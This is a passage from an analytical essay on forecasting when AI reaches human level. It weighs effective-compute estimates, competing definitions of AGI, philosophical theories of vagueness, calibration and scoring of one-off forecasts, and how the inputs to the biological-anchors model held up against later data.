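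Of these items, only experiments have a usable figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Including all of this compute might raise a requirement by about one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the seventeen between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. Comparing a requirement that includes experiments with a training run that excludes them gives an error of about a factor of ten, which is the difference between 7% and 11% in the first section's worked case. This error is easy to avoid by counting the same things on both sides.

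Prices are an even less reliable guide to effective compute. Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes's rough breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, so the gain in effective compute would be a factor of about 40.

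### Reading the scale as capability

If that breakdown is roughly right, data contributed more than the learning algorithms did. This complicates the conversion, because new data can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, suspects that Llama 2 (2023) knows far more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. If so, Qwen3's methods would look like a step backwards on a test of that knowledge, though few people would think it worth measuring. The software factor between two sets of algorithms therefore depends on which tasks we use to compare them.

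The choice of units for performance matters less, because to find the old run that matches a new one, we only need to know which of two models is better. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on a fixed budget with models whose budget grows every year. The gap between them eventually closes if we measure the percentage of tasks they get right, but keeps growing if we count how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so we can use either one to match runs.

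A developer of the AI Futures Project's model, replying to a reader's questions, wrote that they would like to interpret effective compute as abstract "capability". The model's compute requirement already depends on a capability, since the developers infer it from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

This reading is attractive because it places a system on the scale by its abilities. If a company combines reinforcement learning with generated data and long reasoning, nobody has to decide how many FLOP each part was worth.

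The drawback of effective compute is that it may make the forecast true by definition. Suppose a system's effective compute means the amount of 2020 compute that would have produced an equally capable system. The requirement is the amount of 2020 compute that would have produced a human-level one. Then a system is human-level exactly when its effective compute reaches the requirement, whatever happens in the world. If a company built human-level AI with 10^25 physical FLOP, we would conclude that its algorithms were extraordinarily good, and if a run of 10^32 FLOP failed, that its algorithms weren't good enough. We couldn't learn from either result whether the requirement was 10^33 or 10^40.

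Thermometers present a similar difficulty. If "temperature" just means the height of the mercury in a tube, nobody can discover that mercury expands unevenly as it warms. That requires another way of measuring temperature. For effective compute, we can estimate the software factor separately, by running old and new algorithms at several scales, and multiply it by the physical compute the developers used. This gives a prediction of how capable a system will be, which can turn out to be wrong.

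A defender of the common scale can reply that it has passed some tests of this kind. Ho and colleagues calculated their capability numbers without any information about compute or dates, yet the numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They also correlate well with METR's measurements of task length (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, one number per model explains about 81% of the variation on average. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude models, which do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

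Reasoning models, perhaps the biggest change in method since 2020, also fit on the same scale as older models, even though progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues find that leading models began improving about twice as fast that year, going from 0.35 capability units a year to 0.69.

This is a good reason to compare existing systems on a rough common scale, but a weaker reason to trust a conversion at 10^36 FLOP, where nobody has run 2020 algorithms or any others. A forecaster can make the conversion easier by choosing a more recent base year, like the forecaster who gave a distribution for 2023 algorithms. A training run a year or two after the base year needs only a small correction, which researchers can measure by running both sets of algorithms at scales they can afford.

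## Where human level begins: a threshold without a sharp edge

A forecaster who has decided which algorithms and which FLOP to count must also specify what the training run has to produce. Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project each chose a different target, and none of these targets has an exact boundary.

### Three targets

Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect, a tenfold rise in economic growth. In the interview with Filan, she explained that this avoids arguments about whether an AI has feelings or can love. Because an effect on the economy is hard to connect to a training run, she estimates the compute needed to train a single model that would have this effect if people deployed copies of it everywhere. The model could be better than humans at some tasks and have gaps elsewhere, and Cotra thinks it could be somewhat less capable than a human overall.

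The growth rate passes the clarity test, because an informant who knew every fact could look it up. Whether a model is transformative doesn't pass, because the informant would have to ask how many copies businesses can afford to run and whether governments let them. They would also need to know the state of the world the model enters, since a model that would have transformed the economy of 2020 might add little once weaker AI had already sped up growth. A group of specialised models could also transform the economy before any single model could.

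Davidson's threshold is AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, so even a plumber's job includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could make the change within a year if they prioritised it. The percentage weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

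This definition settles several of the informant's questions, but "about 100%" could mean 99% or 99.9%, and a professional could be average or excellent. Davidson also concedes that the share of tasks would be hard to measure, that the economy keeps creating new tasks, and that the definition doesn't specify how much the AI may cost to run.

The automated coder in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It comes closest to passing the test because it concerns one kind of work at one kind of company. The informant might still ask whether deciding what to build counts as coding. The forecasters have also described the milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could have that preference without ever facing the choice, so outsiders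 might not know when a company had reached the milestone.

This milestone is precise but narrow. An automated coder might be unable to run a school or argue a case in court. For general ability, the same forecasters use a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. That milestone is about as vague as Davidson's definition.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

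Small differences in wording can come with very large differences in forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They used two descriptions of AI that outperforms humans at everything:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 1,714 researchers who answered this question gave a combined 50% probability by 2047.
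- **Full automation of labor** arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 774 researchers who answered this question gave a combined 50% probability by 2116.

Both questions included instructions to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much. They point out that only the first question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the second question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation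 that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a "task".

The difference also appeared in a 2016 survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers answered the same two questions. They put high-level machine intelligence about 45 years away and full automation of labor 122 years away.

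But vagueness probably explains only part of it. Grace and colleagues found that the form of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Many of the researchers probably had no settled forecast that a better definition could have brought out. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations would correspond to about 34 orders of magnitude, twice the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution figures, and probably nobody thinks occupations are that much harder to automate than tasks.

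Surveys can also use the same abbreviation for different targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked researchers about "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much weaker requirement than doing every task, which the other survey also calls HLMI.

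### Whether it has already arrived

By 2026, some people thought that human-level AI was no longer a matter for forecasts. They usually called it artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made the case in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert performance in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. They think the best language models had reached the first two, and that the third is too much to ask because hardly any humans reach it. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," said Chen. (LLMs are large language models.)

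A reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects more to the question than to their argument. It also criticizes them for switching from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two were the same.

The argument intensified again when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, as saying, "AGI has arrived." Neither defined AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

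In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejected the claim on the day of the release. He found the system impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He also denied that its success on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, proved it was AGI.

Even the score on that test depends on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the organisation's standard software. AGI Society reports 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Astra's scores on other tests also varied widely, from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

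Both sides can accept all these numbers. Because AI's abilities are uneven, it can satisfy some definitions of human-level years before others. If it improved at everything at the same rate, it would satisfy the loosest and strictest definitions within a short time of each other, and the argument would soon be over. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews two researchers whose definitions are far apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they weren't very good. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent one wouldn't need to read the whole internet.

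The order in which abilities will arrive is also hard to predict. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected that, of 39 specific tasks, AI would take longest to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They thought this would take 27 years, compared with 17 for installing the wiring in a new house. Less than three years later, according to AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Treating that task as the last step before human-level AI would have led to the mistaken conclusion that AI could already wire a house.

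Part of this disagreement is ambiguity, which people can remove by saying which definition they mean. They can also let someone else decide. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, assigned an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel's verdict would have been a definite event, whether or not AGI has a definite boundary. By the time of Astra's release, Brockman said the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in the contract.

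### The grey area in FLOP

Even if everyone defines human-level AI by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, the threshold is still vague because they have to decide how large a share is enough. Davidson's work allows a rough estimate of how much this choice changes the compute needed.

Davidson compares AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks with AI that could readily perform 20% of them. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can perform all the tasks needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of them. A gap of anywhere from about one to eight orders of magnitude seems possible.

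The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude of compute. Comparing human brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would, "extrapolating heroically", gain about 120 points. Training a network ten times as large might take 10 to 100 times as much compute, which makes the gap one or two orders of magnitude. But the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude if AI could learn 20% of tasks from tries lasting seconds but needed tries lasting months for the rest.

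The training run in the first section's worked case, worth 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, had a 7% probability of being enough for all tasks. For 20% of tasks, Davidson's median requirement is 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. With the same standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, the run is only half a standard deviation below the median:

(30 − 32) / 4 = −0.5, which gives 31%

The average of the two is 19%. Two forecasters who report 7% and 31% could agree completely about what the run would produce and disagree only about whether to call it human-level. That choice of definition changes the probability almost as much as the choice between Davidson's two distributions for AI that can do all tasks, which gave 7% and 40% in the first section.

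The width of the band depends on the size of the gap and the amount of compute. With Davidson's smallest gap, one order of magnitude, the band runs from 7% to 11%, and with the largest, eight orders, it runs from 7% to 69%. A gap of four orders gives 31% to 69% at 10^34 FLOP, but at 10^20 FLOP both probabilities are below 0.2%, so the difference between them hardly matters.

A lower limit of 20% is very generous, since few people would call AI human-level if it could do only a fifth of the work. Davidson puts Cotra's transformative model one order of magnitude below AI that can do everything. If that were the loosest acceptable meaning of "human-level", the band at 10^30 would again be only 7% to 11%. The vagueness is therefore a serious problem if the phrase is left undefined, but a fairly small one if we stick to demanding definitions.

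### Three theories of vagueness

Philosophers usually introduce vagueness with a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, AI that can do 20% of tasks is not human-level, and learning one more task out of millions doesn't seem to make it human-level. Repeating that reasoning until the AI can do every task leads to the absurd conclusion that it still isn't human-level.

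Theories of vagueness differ over where this reasoning goes wrong, and so over what a forecaster should say about borderline cases. In the example, there are three possibilities for what a run worth 10^30 FLOP could produce:

| The best AI that the run could produce | Probability | Is it human-level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can do all cognitive tasks | 7% | Yes |
| Can do at least 20% of them, but not all | 24% | Borderline |
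| Can do less than 20% | 69% | No |

Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague terms have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On this view, AI becomes human-level at an exact share of tasks, perhaps 71.3%. The boundary depends on how people use the phrase "human-level", in ways too complicated for anyone to trace, and slightly different usage would have moved it. Someone who guessed 71.3% would therefore be right only by luck, and wouldn't know they were right.

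A forecaster who accepts this can treat the boundary as one more unknown quantity. If it is equally likely to be at 20% or at 100% of tasks, the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough is the 7% plus half of the 24%, or 19%. (Spreading the credence evenly over every boundary between the two medians, measured in orders of magnitude, gives 17%.)

Williamson's theory also weakens the argument against the bare distribution. An informant who knew every fact would know where the boundary was, so vagueness alone wouldn't make "human-level" fail the clarity test. They would still have to ask whether the forecaster meant Cotra's target or Davidson's, because the term is ambiguous as well as vague. The theory's great advantage is that it leaves ordinary logic and probability unchanged. However, it is hard to believe that people's habits could fix an exact boundary for "human-level AI" when specialists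 use the phrase in conflicting ways.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine considers the different ways to make a vague term exact without misusing it, often called sharpenings. For example, "at least 90% of tasks" and "at least 95% of tasks" might both be sharpenings of "human-level". On Fine's account, a claim is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

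If the loosest sharpening of "human level" is 20% of tasks and the strictest is 100%, the claim "10^30 FLOP is enough" has a 7% probability of being true, a 69% probability of being false, and a 24% probability of being neither. A forecaster who follows Fine would naturally report a range from 7%, the probability that the claim is true, to 31%, the probability that it is not false. Averaging these two probabilities would require weights for the sharpenings, which Fine's theory doesn't provide.

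On Fine's account, each sharpening comes with an exact amount of compute, assuming that the algorithms and everything else are fixed. Oddly, "Some exact amount is the requirement" is therefore true, even though it isn't true of any particular amount that it is the requirement. Stalnaker's reply about Bizet and Verdi has the same structure.

**Degrees of truth.** Nicholas J. J. Smith, in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), holds that claims can be partly true. If an AI can do 60% of tasks, "this AI is human-level" might be true to degree 0.5. Smith identifies a person's credence in a claim with its expected degree of truth, meaning the average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. If every borderline outcome in the table counts as half true, the credence is

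0.07 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0 = 0.19

This forecaster also reports 19%, but doesn't think there is a hidden boundary. Their credence that 10^30 FLOP is not enough is 81%, so the two credences still add up to 100%. A common objection is that the degrees of truth look arbitrary, since nothing seems to make the claim true to degree 0.5 instead of 0.52. Another is that, on the usual rules for combining degrees, "this AI is human-level and also isn't" is half true in a borderline case. Many people think such a contradiction should be completely false.

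### Borderline belief and ordinary uncertainty

Suppose the forecaster learns that 10^30 FLOP would produce AI that can do exactly 60% of cognitive tasks. They now know everything relevant about the run, except where Williamson's hidden boundary lies, if there is one. It isn't obvious that they should still be 50% confident that the run is enough for human-level AI.

Hartry Field argues in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) that credences in a claim and its denial should not add up to 100% when the claim might be borderline. In his view, someone who is certain that a claim is borderline should give both the claim and its denial a credence of 0. In the original example, the forecaster would give 7% to "10^30 FLOP is enough" and 69% to "10^30 FLOP is not enough". The remaining 24% is the probability that the case is borderline.

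The probabilities of "enough" and "not enough" need not add up to 100% if a bookmaker pays neither bet in a borderline case. A $100 bet on "enough" would then be worth $7, and a $100 bet on "not enough" would be worth $69. These values match Field's credences. The bet on "enough" would be worth $19 if borderline results paid half and $31 if they paid in full. Each of these values for "enough" is right under one payout rule, so anyone who wants a single probability should first say how borderline results will count.

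Stephen Schiffer, in *Vagueness and Partial Belief* (2000), thinks people have partial beliefs about borderline claims, but that these differ in kind from ordinary uncertainty and combine differently. Someone who is 50% confident that one coin landed heads, and 50% confident about another, should be 25% confident that both did. But if an AI is a borderline case of human-level ability in both law and medicine, then according to Schiffer, someone who half believes each claim could reasonably half believe that it is human-level in both. Adding the second claim doesn't lower their confidence, because neither half belief reflects a risk that the facts will make the claim false.

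The two kinds of belief also call for different plans. One forecaster might think a training run has an even chance of producing AI that can do everything, and will otherwise produce nothing useful. Another might be sure it will produce AI that can do 60% of tasks. Both could say "50%" when asked about human-level AI. The first should prepare for both outcomes, and might pay for research into which one is coming. The second should prepare for a partly automated economy, and would gain nothing from that research.

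Of the 19 percentage points, 7 come from AI that can do everything and 12 from cases that people could argue about indefinitely. This seems a good reason to publish the table's three rows instead of a single 19%, whichever theory of vagueness is correct.

### Forecasting a share of the work

Forecasters can also drop the threshold and predict how much of the work AI can do at each level of effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, does this for the tasks involved in AI research and development. Let E be the effective compute of the best AI and E_half the amount at which AI can automate half of the tasks. Then

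share automated = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

The exponent v controls how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Taking 1/v = 3 as an illustration gives a smooth curve that never reaches 100%:

| Effective compute, as a multiple of E_half | Share of tasks automated |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 million | 99% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% |

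Kwa built the model as a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's, with 8 parameters instead of 33. The original depends heavily on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which Kwa considers too poorly defined for the purpose. Changing one parameter for how that length will grow could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa starts instead from a guess that AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research and development in January 2026. The model's median forecast is that this share will pass 99% in 2032.

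The two models differ on whether full automation has a finite compute requirement. Kwa's has none, because its curve approaches 100% without reaching it. The AI Futures Project uses a similar curve for coding but has it level off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite point. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. If the curves were otherwise the same, the AI Futures Project's would reach 100% at the effective compute where Kwa's reaches 95%, which is 8,000 times E_half in the illustration. Nobody can yet observe AI at that level, so whether there is a finite requirement depends on a modelling choice.

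A smooth curve is useful to a forecaster because an AI that can do 60% of the work no longer has to be classed as human-level or not, and because people can check a predicted share while it is still far below 100%. Davidson's model includes such a curve too, running from 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP to all of them at 10^36, though it also predicts a year for the end point.

But measuring the share still requires a list of tasks, a way to weight them and a rule for when AI has automated one, and each of these can be vague. Kwa's model also covers only AI research and development, so it doesn't predict when AI will match humans at everything else. A reader who wants a date still needs a cut-off. Kwa's headline uses 99%, but someone could just as reasonably choose 99.9%. In the illustration, going from 99% to 99.9% would take another thousandfold increase in effective compute.

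## A forecast that resolves only once: calibration, scoring and partial checks

Even if a forecaster settles which algorithms and which FLOP count, and how much of the work an AI must be able to do, AI can reach human level for the first time only once. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against a new outcome every day, but a distribution over the compute requirement will have at most one outcome to check against.

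### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a certain probability happen about that often. It rains on about 70% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

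One outcome can't establish calibration. The training run in the first section's worked case had a 7% probability of being enough. The observed frequency will be 100% if it succeeds and 0% if it fails. A success would be surprising, but about one in fourteen such forecasts should come true.

Twenty independent forecasts of 7% would be much easier to check than one. If such events happen 7% of the time, five or more successes would occur only about 1% of the time. If they happen 40% of the time, four or fewer would occur only about 5% of the time. Twenty cases would therefore usually be enough to distinguish the two rates, but AI can reach human level for the first time only once.

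A forecaster's confidence in their own calibration can't replace a track record. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and whose credences obey the rules of probability, must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid saw this as a difficulty for the subjective account of probability, because real forecasters are often badly calibrated, and forecasters who obey the rules must give that possibility no weight.

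Calibration is therefore a property of a series of forecasts, which can come from one person or one method. A person can build a record by answering hundreds of questions about elections and prices, but good calibration on those questions doesn't guarantee good calibration about AI. To test the method of comparing machines with brains, someone would have to apply it to many separate abilities and see how often its ranges contained the compute each ability took.

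The method has only a limited track record in forecasting human-level AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in 1999 Moravec changed his forecast from 2010 to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the brain's speed to predict the late 2020s. Cotra's median was 2050. Moravec's first date was wrong, but the other forecasts all concern the same event, so they would all be resolved when human-level AI arrived.

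### Scoring one outcome

A single outcome can still produce a score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating their real credences. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of

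0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Saying 90% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.25, and so would saying 50%.

Forecasters often evaluate a distribution over a quantity with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability density at the true value. When the quantity is measured in orders of magnitude, the density is roughly how much probability the forecaster put on each order of magnitude near that value.

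Suppose two forecasters each give a bell curve over the logarithm of the compute required, measured in 2020 FLOP. Forecaster A's has a median of 10^36 FLOP and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. Forecaster B's has a median of 10^30 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. A company then builds human-level AI with a training run equivalent to 10^31 2020 FLOP. For simplicity, suppose the run was only just large enough, so the requirement is also 10^31 FLOP.

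A's median is 1.25 standard deviations above the outcome, and B's is half a standard deviation below it. The densities are

A: exp(−1.25² / 2) / (4 × 2.507) ≈ 0.046

B: exp(−0.5² / 2) / (2 × 2.507) ≈ 0.176

The outcome was about four times as probable under B's distribution as under A's. A reader who had trusted them equally should now place 80% of their trust in B's. A reader who had favoured A's by 9 to 1 should still favour it, but only by a little over 2 to 1.

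This is evidence, but it doesn't settle which forecaster is better. Under A's own distribution, an outcome favouring B had a 21% probability. Scores from one outcome also reward lucky overconfidence. A third forecaster who had guessed 10^31 FLOP, perhaps for no good reason, with a standard deviation of a tenth of an order of magnitude would beat B by about 23 to 1. Such a forecaster would soon score very badly over many questions, but there is only one question here.

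The company also probably used more compute than it needed. If all we know is that 10^31 FLOP was enough, we should compare the probabilities that A and B gave to a requirement of 10^31 FLOP or less. A gave 11% and B gave 69%, which favours B by about 6.5 to 1.

A bigger problem is the conversion into 2020 FLOP, because estimates of how much algorithms have improved differ so widely. Suppose the figure of 10^31 could be wrong by three orders of magnitude in either direction:

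| True value in 2020 FLOP | A's density | B's density | Which forecast the outcome favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^28 | 0.013 | 0.121 | B, by about 9 to 1 |
| 10^31 | 0.046 | 0.176 | B, by about 4 to 1 |
| 10^34 | 0.088 | 0.027 | A, by about 3 to 1 |

If everybody agreed on how likely each conversion error was, we could average over the possible errors. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the outcome would still favour B by about 3 to 1. But A's supporters would have a reason to argue that algorithms had improved more than people thought, and nobody could train a model with 2020 algorithms and 10^34 FLOP to prove them wrong. The two forecasters would do better to agree on a conversion method before the outcome is known.

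### Training runs that fall short

Until human-level AI arrives, the only direct evidence about how much compute it requires comes from training runs that don't produce it. Suppose there is a sharp threshold, so that a failure rules out every requirement up to the size of the run. The table shows how strongly a failure at each size would favour A over B.

| Largest failed run, in 2020 FLOP | A's probability of failure | B's probability of failure | Evidence for A |
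| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^28 | 98% | 84% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10^30 | 93% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 10^32 | 84% | 16% | 5 to 1 |
| 10^34 | 69% | 2% | 30 to 1 |

Failures can show that an estimate is too low, but not that it is too high. A failure at 10^32 FLOP would hardly distinguish A's forecast from one with a median of 10^45, because A gave that failure a probability of 84% and the other forecast would have given it almost 100%. A failure is also weaker evidence if the developers weren't trying to build human-level AI, made mistakes, or produced a system that some people do call human-level.

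In 2020, Cotra used evidence of this kind to remove most of the probability below 10^23 FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander goes further and says that the anchor with a horizon of seconds "is ruled out", because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI.

That seems too quick, because the horizon in Cotra's formula is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model, not the length of the tasks that the finished model can do. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, which has a horizon of about a second, and some of these models can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor, though developers now add training on longer tasks too. Also, if algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, a 10^27 FLOP run would be equivalent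 to about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP, and the anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP is about forty times that.

### Checking the growth rates

A forecaster can reply that people can check parts of the forecast every year without waiting for human-level AI. Cotra's model predicted how fast spending, chip prices and algorithms would change, and six years of data are now available.

In February 2026, Alexander compared the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected with the growth that occurred, using figures that Crox had taken from Epoch AI. They expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a factor of about 600 and the observed rate to about 140,000. If effective compute still had to grow by six orders of magnitude, that would take about six years at the higher rate and eleven at the lower one.

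The 10.7 is the product of a 3.6-fold annual increase in physical compute and a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. (The expected growth in effective compute was also 3.6-fold, by coincidence.) Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy. They didn't allow for companies training each model for longer, which added a little to the shortfall. About three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, came from expecting algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year.

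Cotra based her estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 network. The most efficient 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on such a narrow, well-defined problem would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years.

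This adjustment made the estimate worse, although 1.7 would also have been too low. Alexander cites later research that found the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks. He puts AlexNet's task among the easy ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a related criticism, which Alexander quotes approvingly. The model treated growth rates as fixed numbers, so its dates reflected great uncertainty about the compute requirement but almost none about how fast the world would approach it. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median date that forecasters were typically giving by 2026. Someone could have accepted every anchor and still thought the distribution over dates was too narrow.

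The check was worthwhile because it found a large error that would otherwise have stayed in the forecast for decades. But growth rates can change after people measure them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. This figure covers all AI chips sold worldwide, not the largest training run, so it doesn't settle any of Cotra's inputs, but it is a reason not to extend the 10.7 figure indefinitely.

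### What the tournament forecasters expected

Other forecasters did worse on some of the same questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs. The last column below gives later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI's data.

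| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023; about $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
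| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 9 months |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |

Only the forecasts in the first two rows have reached their dates. The others describe trends that continue for years or decades, so the recent figures are only early evidence. So far, the superforecasters have been further off than Cotra on everything except algorithms. Their forecast for the largest training run proved too low within a year, even though they made it about two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date.

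The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters. They predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for large companies' discounts, which she put at a factor of two or three. On efficiency, the tournament covered only image recognition, the measure that had misled Cotra.

With the superforecasters' medians for these inputs, Cotra's model gives a median year of about 2090 instead of 2050, and the probability of enough compute by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%. Hadshar finds that the spending forecast contributes most to the difference.

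The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, so Hadshar left Cotra's distribution unchanged. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted it. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The tournament defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, which isn't quite Cotra's definition, but this seems unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. The superforecasters may have doubted the anchors, or doubted that enough compute would lead to such growth. We can't tell which from their answers about prices and spending.

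### A corrected date and an untested requirement

Alexander draws an encouraging conclusion from the errors. Crox's updated version of Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes". It can look as if Cotra and Davidson estimated the compute requirement about right and only got the growth rates wrong.

But Crox changed the requirement too. The effect of each change on the date of full economic automation was as follows:

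| Change to Davidson's model | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

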